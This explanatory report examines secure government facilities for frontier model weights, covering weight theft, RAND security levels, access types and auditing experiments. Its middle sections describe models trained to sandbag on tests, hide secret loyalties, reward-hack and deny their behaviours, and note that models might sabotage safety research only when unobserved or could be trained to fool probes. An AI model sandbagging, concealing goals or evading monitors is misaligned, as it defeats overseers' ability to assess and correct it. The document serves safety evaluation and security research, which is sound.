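# Secure facilities for government research on frontier model weights

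## What would a secure facility for frontier weights be?

A secure facility for frontier weights is a guarded site, with its own computers, where government researchers can study the inner workings of one of the most capable current AI models. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI train these models and closely guard their weights, the numbers that make up each model. A government department usually uses a model as any customer does, by sending it text and reading the reply. Public bodies that test new models, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also work mostly from the outside. Some safety research needs deeper access. A government laboratory seems a suitable place for it because governments already run buildings designed to keep secrets from foreign intelligence services,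 but it would also be one more place from which somebody could steal the model.

### What the weights are

A language model converts a user's text into numbers, combines them with a huge set of fixed numbers called weights, and converts the result back into text. During training, a program runs the model on an enormous quantity of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, defined weights in 2024 as the numerical values that a model has learned during training.

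Finding these numbers costs far more than using them. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text. A thief would avoid the training cost and pay only to run the model. Besides the weights, RAND lists only two things the thief would need: computing power and the architecture, or plan of the calculation, which a skilled person might infer from the structure of the weights.

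A hypothetical model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would take up 1 terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Copying it would take about two and a quarter hours at one gigabit per second, or about three months at one megabit per second. RAND puts real frontier models in the range of terabytes, so this example is modest in size. A thief willing to accept some loss of quality could also shrink the file by storing each weight at lower precision. At half a byte per weight, the example model would take up 500 gigabytes.

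Weights are easier to protect than design ideas because of their size. An engineer can memorise an idea, but a thief has to transfer a terabyte of data over a cable or carry it out on a storage device. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that an organisation can keep weights in one place on secured servers, whereas know-how spreads across documents, conversations and people's memories. It therefore makes sense to consider a dedicated building for weights.

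### Why a stolen copy cannot be recalled

Someone who steals a file by copying it leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. If it does notice, it has no way to delete the copy. Developers face the same problem when they publish a model on purpose and later want to withdraw it. A hosting website can delete the file, but anyone who has downloaded it can pass it on. NTIA recounts that the French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central party that could withdraw it.

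Thieves would also escape the developer's safeguards, which are of two kinds. Some belong to the service through which customers use the model: filters that screen requests and answers, logs of who asked what, and the power to close an account. These are separate from the weights, so they don't apply when somebody runs the weights elsewhere. Other safeguards are in the weights themselves, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Thieves would get these with the file but could easily remove them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites several experiments in which fine-tuning, a short round of further training, almost entirely undid a model's safety training with a small number of harmful examples.

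Customers of a closed service also sometimes get around its safeguards by wording a request cleverly. The developer can then study the trick, correct the model for everyone at once and ban the customer, but it can do none of this with a stolen copy.

Both leaks and thefts are rare in the public record. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a competent spy service would leave the victim no evidence to document.

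### Access, air gaps and clearances

Black-box access lets researchers send inputs to a model and read its outputs, but not see what happens in between. With white-box access, they can read or change the weights and the model's internal activity, either directly or through an interface. Grey-box access covers the range between the two, where the developer discloses some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word.

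Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of white-box access. With full white-box access, researchers have the model's weights. With de facto white-box access, they can run any procedure they like on the model through an interface, but cannot copy its parameters. In the paper's comparison of techniques, researchers with de facto access can still retrain the model, trace its internal mechanisms and use its internals to search for inputs that make it fail. If that holds in practice, researchers can study a model without possessing it. It may not hold completely. Casper and colleagues warn that a patient user could reconstruct the weights from some harmless-looking outputs, and in 2024 they still considered the design of a flexible and secure interface an open research problem.

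An air-gapped computer system has no network connection to the outside world. Staff carry data in and out by hand, on drives or discs. A remote attacker therefore needs someone with access, a tampered component or a way to pick up stray signals from the equipment. An air gap does little to stop an employee from copying the weights onto a pocket-sized terabyte drive and carrying them out.

A security clearance is a government's decision, after a background investigation, that a person may see secrets up to a certain level. A cleared facility is a site that the government has accredited for classified work and that only people with a clearance may enter. The strictest common American type is the Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility, or SCIF, which is used for closely held intelligence. US rules for SCIFs cover wall construction, alarms, entry control, soundproofing and the shielding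 of electronic emissions.

A developer can adopt these building rules without the government's accreditation. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, adopts them for the highest of RAND's five security levels, which grade protection by the strongest attacker it is likely to stop. Under this standard, the company's chief security officer accredits the site, and company vetting replaces the government clearance. The draft leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough. A SCIF's accreditation covers the building and the handling of secrets in it, but it is little evidence of whether the computers inside would stop an authorised user from copying a file.

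### Three arrangements

Government researchers can work with frontier weights in three main ways. These differ in who owns the building, who holds the keys (the secret numbers that decrypt the weights), who can read the weights and who can switch the system off.

| | Government-held copy | Developer-run enclave | Work at the developer's site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the building | Government | Government | Developer |
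| Holder of the keys | Government | Developer | Developer |
| Who can read the weights | Government administrators and the researchers they authorise | Authorised developer staff; researchers work through an interface | Developer staff; visitors as far as the developer permits |
| Who can switch it off | Government | Developer, by withholding keys; government, by cutting the power | Developer |

If the government holds its own copy, the laboratory receives the file and everything needed to open it. Its researchers can retrain the model, examine its internals and keep the same version for years so that others can repeat an experiment. The laboratory's system administrators can also read the weights, and so can anyone who corrupts an administrator. The developer can rely on its contract and the law, but it has no technical means of counting the copies or confirming that the government has deleted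 them.

A developer-run enclave is an isolated system on government premises that remains under the developer's technical control. Ordinary encryption is not enough to protect the weights, because they have to be decrypted while the model runs, and whoever controls the machine could then read them from its memory (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Confidential computing is the proposed remedy. The hardware keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip, and it issues an attestation, a signed proof of which software is running there. The developer releases its keys only to software it has approved. *AI Security Priorities*, the 2026 paper by Gekker and colleagues, says this lets a developer run a closed model on hardware it does not own, but calls the gap between demonstrations and working systems substantial.

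*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes one small trial of the principle, in which OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, placed a model from Anthropic and a set of biology questions from UK AISI in one secure enclave. Anthropic could not see the questions, UK AISI could not see the weights, and the hardware certified that it ran only the code that both had approved. Once everything was in place, the run took under two hours. Research would strain the approval process far more than this fixed test did, because researchers write new code every day.

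An air gap complicates the developer's control because the company cannot shut down its enclave remotely. It would need staff on site, or keys that expire and have to be replaced in person.

In the third arrangement, researchers travel to the developer's premises, where the weights stay, so no second copy is needed. Casper and colleagues propose hosting outside auditors in a secure research environment there, and compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, visit nuclear sites. The disadvantage for the government is that the company can observe the researchers who are studying it, and they could hardly use classified material, such as secret test questions about weapons, on the company's machines.

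### Using, testing and researching a model

A government might want a frontier model on its premises for three purposes, which public discussion often conflates. The first is ordinary work, as at Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, which runs an OpenAI model on its own supercomputer. Analysts or scientists want to ask the model questions about secret data that cannot leave the building, so the model has to be brought in. They need only black-box access, so the weights could stay sealed from every user, but the system has to serve many people reliably.

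Testing before release checks whether a model has dangerous abilities while the developer can still hold it back or add safeguards, so it has to fit the developer's release schedule. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside testers often get only black-box access, and for days rather than weeks; UK AISI and the research group Apollo had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. These testers need fast access to the newest version, if possible with the safety filters off, so a facility that takes three months to admit a new model would be useless to them.

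Researchers who study a model's internals try to learn why it behaves as it does and whether methods for detecting or correcting bad behaviour work. They need white-box access to an unchanging version of the model for months, sometimes longer. They record its internal activity, alter the weights and compare the results, and each altered version is another file to guard. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues would confine all such work to an inner zone that runs only tested and signed code, and whose outgoing connection physically has too little bandwidth to carry the weights out. Recordings of a large model's internal activity can also run to terabytes, so researchers would have to analyse them inside the zone too.

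A government that has installed a model for its analysts has not built a research laboratory, even if the machines are the same. The analysts' system may not let anyone see the model's internals, and its terms of use may forbid altering the weights. Quick, successful tests also do not show that a government body could look after a copy of the weights for a year.

### What a facility would have to justify

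The case for building a secure facility depends on whether the research gained outweighs the risk added. The gain includes only findings that researchers could not have reached through a developer's interface, on a visit to its offices or with a model that anyone can download. Likewise, the risk includes only what the facility adds, since weights could be stolen from the developer with or without a government site. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind gives misuse and the loss of intellectual property as reasons for guarding weights, and acknowledges that training a large model leaves many people with access to them. A second site adds its own staff, suppliers and machines, to an extent that differs among the arrangements in the table.

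The harm from a theft and the value of research both change over time. In early 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best openly downloadable models less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists, a stolen copy of the example model would do most of its harm in the first year or so, before anyone could download something as capable for free. That is also when research on the model could still influence how people use it.

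## What does access to the weights add to safety research?

White-box access lets researchers observe and alter a model's internal computations and retrain the model. Since 2025 several groups, including UK AISI, have measured how much this helps by hiding a behaviour in a model and counting how often investigators with different tools find it. In these experiments, retraining brought out hidden abilities that questioning had missed. Tools for reading a model's internal activity gave useful clues in some cases and false alarms in others, and skilful questioning often worked better.

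### What researchers read and change

A large language model processes text in dozens of layers. Each layer converts every token into a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Unlike the weights, the activations change with the text.

The simplest tool for reading activations is a linear probe. Researchers record the activations while the model processes statements labelled as one of two kinds, such as honest and dishonest, and compute a list of multipliers, w, that best separates the two. For a new text with activations h, the probe's score is w·h, the sum of each activation times its multiplier. A high score means the activations resemble those from the dishonest examples. Other tools need no labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks the activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once, so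 people can often name each one. The logit lens converts the activations of a middle layer straight into words, as if the model had stopped there. The developer's software could run any of these tools and return only the scores, features or words, so researchers do not need the weights themselves.

Activations can also provide evidence that a fault is absent, which is hard to get from tests. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user's views. A tester who sees only the answers can collect examples of pandering, but finding none proves little, because the next question might produce one. But if no probe can detect from the activations whether a user claims to be conservative or liberal, the model probably cannot adjust its answers to the user's politics. This argument depends on the quality of the probe, since the information may be present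 in a form that a simple probe misses.

Steering changes the activations while the model is running. Researchers record the activations for pairs of contrasting texts, such as an honest and a dishonest reply to the same question, and subtract one from the other to get a direction, v, associated with honesty. They then add a multiple of v to the activations h at one layer, so that the next layer receives h + αv, and see how the replies change. Steering can show that some activity affects what the model writes, whereas a probe shows only that the activity is correlated with dishonesty. To support steering, the interface would have to accept numbers from the researcher and insert them in the middle of the calculation.

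A gradient measures how much a result would change if each number it depends on changed slightly. To find inputs that make a model fail, researchers define a score for the failure, such as the probability that the model complies with a forbidden request, and compute the gradient of that score with respect to the input. The gradient shows which changes are worth trying, so researchers don't have to guess. The method works best on images, because a pixel can become slightly brighter but there is nothing halfway between two words. For text, researchers use approximations or alter the model's activations instead of the words, which is called a latent-space attack. Casper and colleagues point out that gradient searches find model failures triggered by apparent gibberish that a human tester would be very unlikely to type. They also acknowledge that people wrote some of the most effective attacks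 on language models. The developer's software could compute the gradients on the developer's machines and give researchers only the inputs that caused a failure.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to make the behaviour in the researchers' examples more likely. If a handful of examples produces an ability that the model seemed to lack, the model probably had it already. Researchers can fine-tune a model even without a copy of its weights, as OpenAI has let customers do with GPT-3.5 through an interface. Charnock and colleagues class fine-tuning on the researcher's own examples as grey-box access, and as white-box only if the researcher also chooses the loss function, the formula that scores the model's errors.

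Researchers can also compare a model before and after further training by running the same text through both versions and subtracting one set of activations from the other. In a 2025 experiment by Minder and colleagues, cited in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent used these differences to infer the subject of the extra training significantly more accurately than methods based on prompting did. The comparison works through an interface as long as the developer keeps the older version available.

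An interface could therefore support all of this work, though with less flexibility. Returning only a probe's score is safer than returning the activations, because detailed outputs could help a thief reconstruct the weights. But researchers then cannot try analyses that the interface's designers did not foresee. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise in which researchers get complete access to a mock version of the model, write their code on it and then submit the code to run on the real one. This suits planned experiments better than open-ended exploration, where researchers choose each step based on the last result.

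### The argument for white-box access

Casper and colleagues made an early case for access to the weights in 2024. They argued that a model has far too many possible inputs to test more than a tiny fraction, so testers have to guess which ones matter. They miss failures that do not resemble their guesses, such as backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. A developer that knows the tests can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model to explain its decisions does not solve the problem, because its explanations often do not match the process that produced the answer.

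*AI Integrity*, a 2026 paper on backdoors and secret loyalties, applies the argument to national security. A secret loyalty is a hidden tendency to serve the interests of some person, company or state. The paper concludes that black-box tests alone are not enough for security purposes and recommends combining white-box tests with audits of the training data.

An experiment from the same year supports the first half of that conclusion. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) trained small open-weight models to favour a particular beneficiary in certain situations, then tested them with five black-box techniques, giving auditors more information at each of four levels. At the first three levels, every technique had a detection rate of zero on every model, even though auditors at the third level knew what activated the behaviour. An automated tool that holds long probing conversations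 with a model also could not reliably tell the disloyal models from untouched ones. All these methods failed as long as the auditors did not know whom the model favoured. This is strong evidence against relying on questions, but it does not show that white-box methods would have succeeded.

The opposing case rests on the strengths of black-box tests. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, and lists its advantages: the results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice, the tests work on any model whatever its design, and this access carries less risk than deeper kinds. The paper leaves open when auditors need more. With a probe, by contrast, researchers must interpret the reading before they can draw conclusions about behaviour, which has proved seriously difficult in practice.

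### UK AISI's sandbagging game

A model sandbags when it performs below its real ability on a test, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. Researchers at UK AISI, Anthropic and the research group FAR.AI tested whether evaluators would notice sandbagging (Taylor, Black et al., 2025, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*). A red team of three or four people prepared five models from openly available ones. They trained two to underperform unless the input contained a hidden password. The other three were decoys that did not sandbag, though two had odd habits that might look suspicious. A blue team of similar size then had to identify the sandbaggers. The table gives the blue team's stated confidence that each model was sandbagging, first without and then with permission to fine-tune.

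| Model | What the red team had made | Confidence without fine-tuning | Confidence with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on most tests, imitating a weaker model | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger on hacking exercises only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent, but overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent, but sometimes switches language | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

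In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes for deception. It classified only Oak correctly, and it recommended Cedar as the one model fit for release. Most of its errors came from prompting. The team expected a well-chosen prompt to raise a sandbagger's score more than an innocent model's, but many prompts, including some unrelated to the task, raised the innocent models' scores at least as much as Cedar's. Reading the transcripts did not help with Cedar either, because its wrong answers looked just like the honest mistakes of the weaker model it imitated.

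The probes would have helped the team somewhat more, but it did not trust them enough to act on them. Cedar's deception scores were clearly raised across many tests. But double negatives also set off the probes in Baobab and Oak, and the team had no good way to correct for this. On Maple, the team got a false alarm because it had compared the scores with too small a sample of ordinary conversations.

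Earlier results had been more encouraging. In *White box control at UK AISI*, Bloom and Taylor studied small open models instructed to sandbag on simple tasks. Their deception probes performed consistently well, while a second model that read the written reasoning seemed to do worse as the tasks became harder. In the later game, unlike in this study, a red team chose the models' habits to fool the probes. The rules still protected the probes by barring the red team from training its models directly against white-box detectors, which earlier research had shown to be possible.

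In the second phase the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune. It trained the model repeatedly on one correct worked answer to a test question, then ran the test again. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team became almost certain that Cedar was a sandbagger. It also stopped suspecting Maple. The team still judged only two of the five models correctly, partly because it ran out of time. It wrongly cleared Oak because it had not trained any model on the hacking exercises, the only tests on which Oak underperformed. After the game the researchers found that a single worked example would have raised Oak's score on those exercises by about 35 percentage points.

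Fine-tuning was better at removing sandbagging than at diagnosing it. Models that were not sandbagging sometimes improved too, by 10 percentage points for Baobab on hard science questions, so an improvement does not prove that a model was sandbagging. An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be needs the restored score more than the diagnosis. However, fine-tuning requires correct answers to train on, which may be unavailable for open-ended research tasks. Training on one kind of task also did not restore Oak's performance on another. Taylor and colleagues caution that a model locked with a password may be easier to unlock than one whose underperformance comes from its own reasoning.

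UK AISI concluded that black-box methods were largely ineffective and that the promising methods require deeper access than outside evaluators often get. This confirms part of what Casper and colleagues had argued, but it does not show that evaluators need to possess the model. Although the blue team had the complete weights, it could have run both the probes and the fine-tuning through a developer's interface. Because the team trained on its own examples, the most useful technique in the exercise would count as grey-box access in Charnock and colleagues' classification.

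### Where questioning worked as well or better

The blue team had done better in a trial game with simpler models. In 40 person-hours, using only transcripts and prompts, it identified one of two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged no others. Sheshadri and colleagues report another fairly successful game from 2025, in which Marks and colleagues asked four teams to find a model's hidden objective and three succeeded. The objective was reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a training process scores answers. Four teams are too few to show how much each kind of access contributed, and people cannot replay such a game once they know the answer. Later experiments have therefore used AI models as the investigators.

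In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model gave hints about a secret word, one followed an encoded instruction, and one tailored its advice to the user's gender. A smaller model then tried to guess each secret with the help of various tools. The best tool was prefilling, in which the researcher writes the first words of the model's reply, such as an announcement that the secret is about to follow, and the model continues. Prefilling and a related technique, in which the model writes the user's next message, led to the right answer more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender, but hardly any tool worked for the secret word.

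White-box tools also improved the guesses about the instruction and the gender, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without drawing on its secret, in which case its activations contain little trace of the secret. They also report a mistake in an earlier draft, where they had trained two of the model families almost entirely on material related to the secret. This left such strong traces in the activations that white-box tools looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word. Mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation removed the problem. Other experiments of this kind could contain the same flaw, which would make white-box tools look better than they are.

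*AuditBench* is a larger comparison, for which Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The behaviours ranged from constant flattery to a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to admit it, which produced 56 models. An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses each time.

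The agent found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of its runs when it used only ordinary conversation. Its three best tools were all black-box, and in each one a helper model wrote many varied prompts and passed on the replies. The success rate was 58.0% when the target continued raw text, 53.2% when it wrote the user's messages and 51.6% with prefilling. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest quarter of the models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models that had received the stronger training against admissions. Steering towards honesty was the worst tool, at 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

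The figures partly reflect how well the agent used its tools. When a model had learned to cheat on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code, the sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming problems. This was the right clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour. A more capable investigator might have pursued the clue, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between tools and agents to narrow as agents improve. On the hardest quarter of the models, however, no tool of either kind raised the success rate by more than about two percentage points.

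The techniques that worked best in both experiments need only text, but customers of a chat service may not be able to use them. The researcher must be able to write the start of the model's reply, or to send raw text without the usual division into user and assistant. Cywiński and colleagues class these as black-box methods but note that they go beyond standard access. A developer could give a government laboratory this kind of access without revealing anything about the model's internals. The developer would give up far less than by sharing the weights, and on this evidence the access would often be more useful to researchers.

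*Pando* (2026) helps explain why the experiments disagree. This benchmark varies whether the model explains its decisions truthfully, falsely or not at all. It gives black-box and white-box investigators the same questions and answers, so that white-box tools don't get credit for what better questioning would have revealed. With truthful explanations, black-box prompting matched or beat every white-box method. When the explanations were missing or false, most white-box methods still failed. The exception was gradient-based attribution, which measures how strongly each part of the input influences the decision.

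A later experiment points the same way. *How to train your model organism* (2026) tested models with planted biases in clinical decisions, and found that purely black-box audits succeeded more often when the models' written reasoning mentioned the bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. This fits the failure against Cedar, which had learned to underperform without any visible reasoning about it. White-box access is most valuable when a model's text doesn't reflect what drives its behaviour, because questioning the model is then less likely to work. This is also the case that worries governments most.

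### Planted behaviours and real ones

All these experiments need a known answer, so the researchers plant the behaviour themselves, usually with brief fine-tuning. Such training changes a small and fairly easily interpreted part of a model's activity. Sheshadri and colleagues note that this may make their models easier to audit than models that develop a fault gradually during ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) adds that results vary considerably with how researchers train the test models, and that it is unclear whether a tool's advantage carries over to behaviours that arise naturally.

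Government evaluators have to study natural behaviours, not ones planted by researchers, and mostly from the outside. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how the institute placed frontier models in simulated scenarios as research assistants at an AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. The institute also checked whether the models could tell a test from real use, since a model that could might behave well only when tested. When asked directly, the models did little better than chance. The institute still warns that it might miss a model inclined to sabotage, because the model might act only when highly confident that nobody would catch it, or wait for some other trigger. Better scenarios can reduce this uncertainty but not remove it. Reliably reading a model's intentions from its activations would help far more, but no method has yet proved reliable,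 even on planted behaviours.

This gives governments a reason to want white-box access for developing methods as well as applying them. The experiments above ran on open-weight models, many of them far smaller than frontier models. Researchers can learn a good deal from these models, but they have to work on a frontier model to find out whether a probe designed on a small one still gives correct readings there.

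### What the weights do not contain

Some questions are easier to answer from the training data than from the model. In *AuditBench*, one planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treat everyone else normally. Ordinary questioning rarely revealed it, and none of the white-box tools helped. But the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another when it had the model write the user's messages. The simulated users repeatedly claimed to work at Anthropic, as the users in the training conversations had. The tool worked because it reproduced part of the training data, which an investigator with access to that data could have read directly.

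Casper and colleagues call such material outside-the-box access. Besides training data, it includes source code, documentation and the developer's own test results. They cite audits that found overlooked hateful and child-abuse material in widely used training sets. In their comparison of techniques, even complete white-box access does not allow an audit of the data or training methods. Researchers can use the weights to find a fault in a model, but they usually need the developer's records to trace it to a bad batch of examples or deliberate sabotage. A government laboratory that received only the weights would lack those records, while one with good access to the records and an interface to the model could investigate both the fault and its origin.

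*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside researchers' access to model internals, source code and training data as currently highly limited and dependent on the developer's discretion.

### The least access each task needs

An interface can in principle run all these operations on a model's internals, so the reasons for wanting the weights themselves are mostly practical. Researchers who hold the weights can try an unforeseen method without asking the developer, work without the developer watching, and keep a version that the developer has withdrawn. For the last purpose, a promise from the developer to preserve the model would be enough if the government trusted it.

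The table shows the minimum access each kind of research requires. More access may make the research faster, and an isolated enclave may support some operations better than others.

| Research task | What researchers read or change | Least access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Test behaviour in scenarios | Inputs and replies | Black-box |
| Draw out secrets by prefilling or raw text | Inputs, including the start of the reply | Black-box, with an interface beyond ordinary chat |
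| Estimate how likely a rare answer is | Probability of each possible next token | Grey-box |
| Bring out hidden abilities with worked examples | Weights, by fine-tuning | Grey-box, through a fine-tuning interface |
| Fine-tune with a new loss function | Weights, by a training method of the researcher's choice | White-box, through an interface |
| Look for deception with probes or sparse autoencoders | Activations | White-box, through an interface |
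| Test what a pattern of activity does by steering | Activations, changed during the run | White-box, through an interface |
| Search for inputs that cause failures | Gradients | White-box, through an interface |
| Compare two versions from the inside | Activations of both versions | White-box, through an interface to both |
| Trace a fault to its origin | Training data, code and records | Outside-the-box; weights alone are not enough |
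| Keep a model for later study without relying on the developer | The complete set of weights | The raw file |

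## How much security do frontier weights need, and what do developers demand?

How much protection the weights need depends on who wants to steal them. In May 2024 RAND published a scale that sorts attackers into five grades and describes the level of security that would probably stop each one. RAND judged that the highest level could not yet be achieved, and in 2025 the scale's lead author still saw no facility that could provide it while making full use of a frontier model. Google and Anthropic have published security targets well below that level and largely judge for themselves whether they have met them.

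### Five grades of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 who worked at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. The others came from the security industry, had previously worked at frontier AI organisations or specialised in insider threats. RAND used their advice to grade attacks by operational capacity (OC), meaning the people, time, money and existing tools behind a single operation.

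| Grade | People and time | Budget | Head start | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional, for weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking tools | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for months; or one insider | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; for an insider, existing access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
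| OC4 | 100 specialists, for a year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, for years | Up to $1 billion | Decades of state infrastructure, and methods years ahead of public knowledge | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations |

The grades describe operations rather than countries. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. A leading state would therefore mount an OC5 attack on a laboratory only if it wanted the laboratory's model more than almost anything else it could steal.

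RAND puts both senior researchers and crime syndicates in OC3 because robust defences against them cost about the same, although the measures differ. A senior researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a syndicate, but can already reach the systems the syndicate has to break into.

Foreign agencies can also recruit insiders, and RAND thinks this is easier than most people assume. Recruiters can hide that they work for a foreign state and invent a cause that suits the employee, such as transparency for someone who thinks the company is too secretive, or a plan to slow AI down for someone who thinks it is advancing too fast. Some researchers who want to work in a government safety laboratory may well hold one of these views.

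### Thirty-eight ways to steal the weights

RAND listed 38 attack vectors, or methods of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover familiar hacking methods: running unauthorised code, stealing passwords and other credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. The remaining four are unusual ways into data and networks (including air-gapped ones), physical intrusion, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery and extortion.

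Most of these vectors have worked against real targets. RAND also included a few that, according to several experts, states had used in secret, and some newer ones that most of the experts who commented considered likely. Some are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each grade of attacker. A score of 1 means that a single operation has at most a 20% chance of success, and each further point raises that range by 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if it does not obtain them. The experts also assumed that the victim was an average technology company with basic security, plus whatever specific defence the attack is designed to defeat. The scores are therefore not estimates of how often attackers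 would steal weights from a guarded government site.

Bribing or persuading an employee scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Planting a trained agent among job applicants scores 1 for OC1 to OC3, 3 for OC4, and 5 for OC5. Planting an agent is one of eight vectors that RAND considers probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, although a summary figure in the same report gives about a dozen. A company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against any of these vectors.

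The existence of additional, less secure copies of the data is an attack vector especially relevant to a government laboratory. RAND scores it 2 for the two lowest grades of attacker, 3 for OC3 and 5 for both grades of state attacker. RAND points out that a thief can take the weights from a less secure copy even if the rest of the developer's security is comprehensive. A government-held copy would have to be at least as secure as the developer's own, or it would become the obvious target.

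RAND gives several reasons why its scores for states may be too low. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew about had never become public. A state can also reuse a hacking tool it has already developed at little extra cost, so the cost of developing the tool is a poor guide to the cost of the next attack.

The scores are also rough. RAND describes them as a "center of mass" of expert opinion, not a mathematical average, and most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The scores also date from before AI models became useful for hacking. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk by the co-leader of a group working towards the highest security level, gives the example of somebody using OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. If such tools get better,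 a team with an OC3 budget may be able to carry out attacks that RAND expected only from a state.

### What each security level adds

Each security level has the same number as the attackers it is meant to stop, so SL3 is meant to stop OC3. RAND matched each defence to the attack it counters and put it in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that attack. It then revised the lists with the experts, partly to add backup defences. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

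SL1 and SL2 are mostly good corporate practice. At SL2, the developer keeps the weights only on servers, never on laptops, stores the encryption keys in a dedicated system and hires outside testers. SL2 does not address insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Only SL3 through SL5 matter for a government facility.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers it should stop | Crime syndicates and insiders | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |
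| Where the weights are | A few central locations, on dedicated machines | Equipment physically separate from everything else | A completely isolated network, or sealed devices |
| How people use them | Through copy-resistant interfaces | Through special-purpose hardware, with confidential computing | In person on the isolated network, or through a sealed device |
| Limit on outgoing data | On some interfaces, for example 1% of the weights' size a year | In hardware on every connection, for example 5% of the weights' size a year in total | From the isolated network, 50 gigabytes a month by all routes |
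| Staff | Background checks; screening every six months for people with access | A reliability programme like the one for US nuclear weapons staff | Nobody works with the system alone; bodyguards or similar protection for key people |
| Site | Two locked doors or checkpoints on every route; regular searches for hidden devices | No phones or other digital devices near the weights | Armed guards; protection equivalent to Top Secret/SCI |
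| Independent layers of defence | Two | Four | Eight |

Top Secret/SCI is the US category of intelligence kept in SCIFs. RAND asks for equivalent protection but does not require the government to accredit the site.

A layer counts as independent only if it would keep the weights safe after every other layer had failed. Stopping a state takes more layers because states collect zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. An attacker with enough zero-days might get through two layers by using one on each.

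The hardware limits at SL4 rely on the size of the weights. For the 1-terabyte example model, 5% a year is 50 gigabytes. Spread evenly, that is about 13 kilobits per second, roughly a quarter of the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem. This is enough for a great deal of text, but a thief who used the entire connection would need 20 years to remove all the weights. An intruder who takes over the software cannot raise the limit, because the cable or other hardware sets it.

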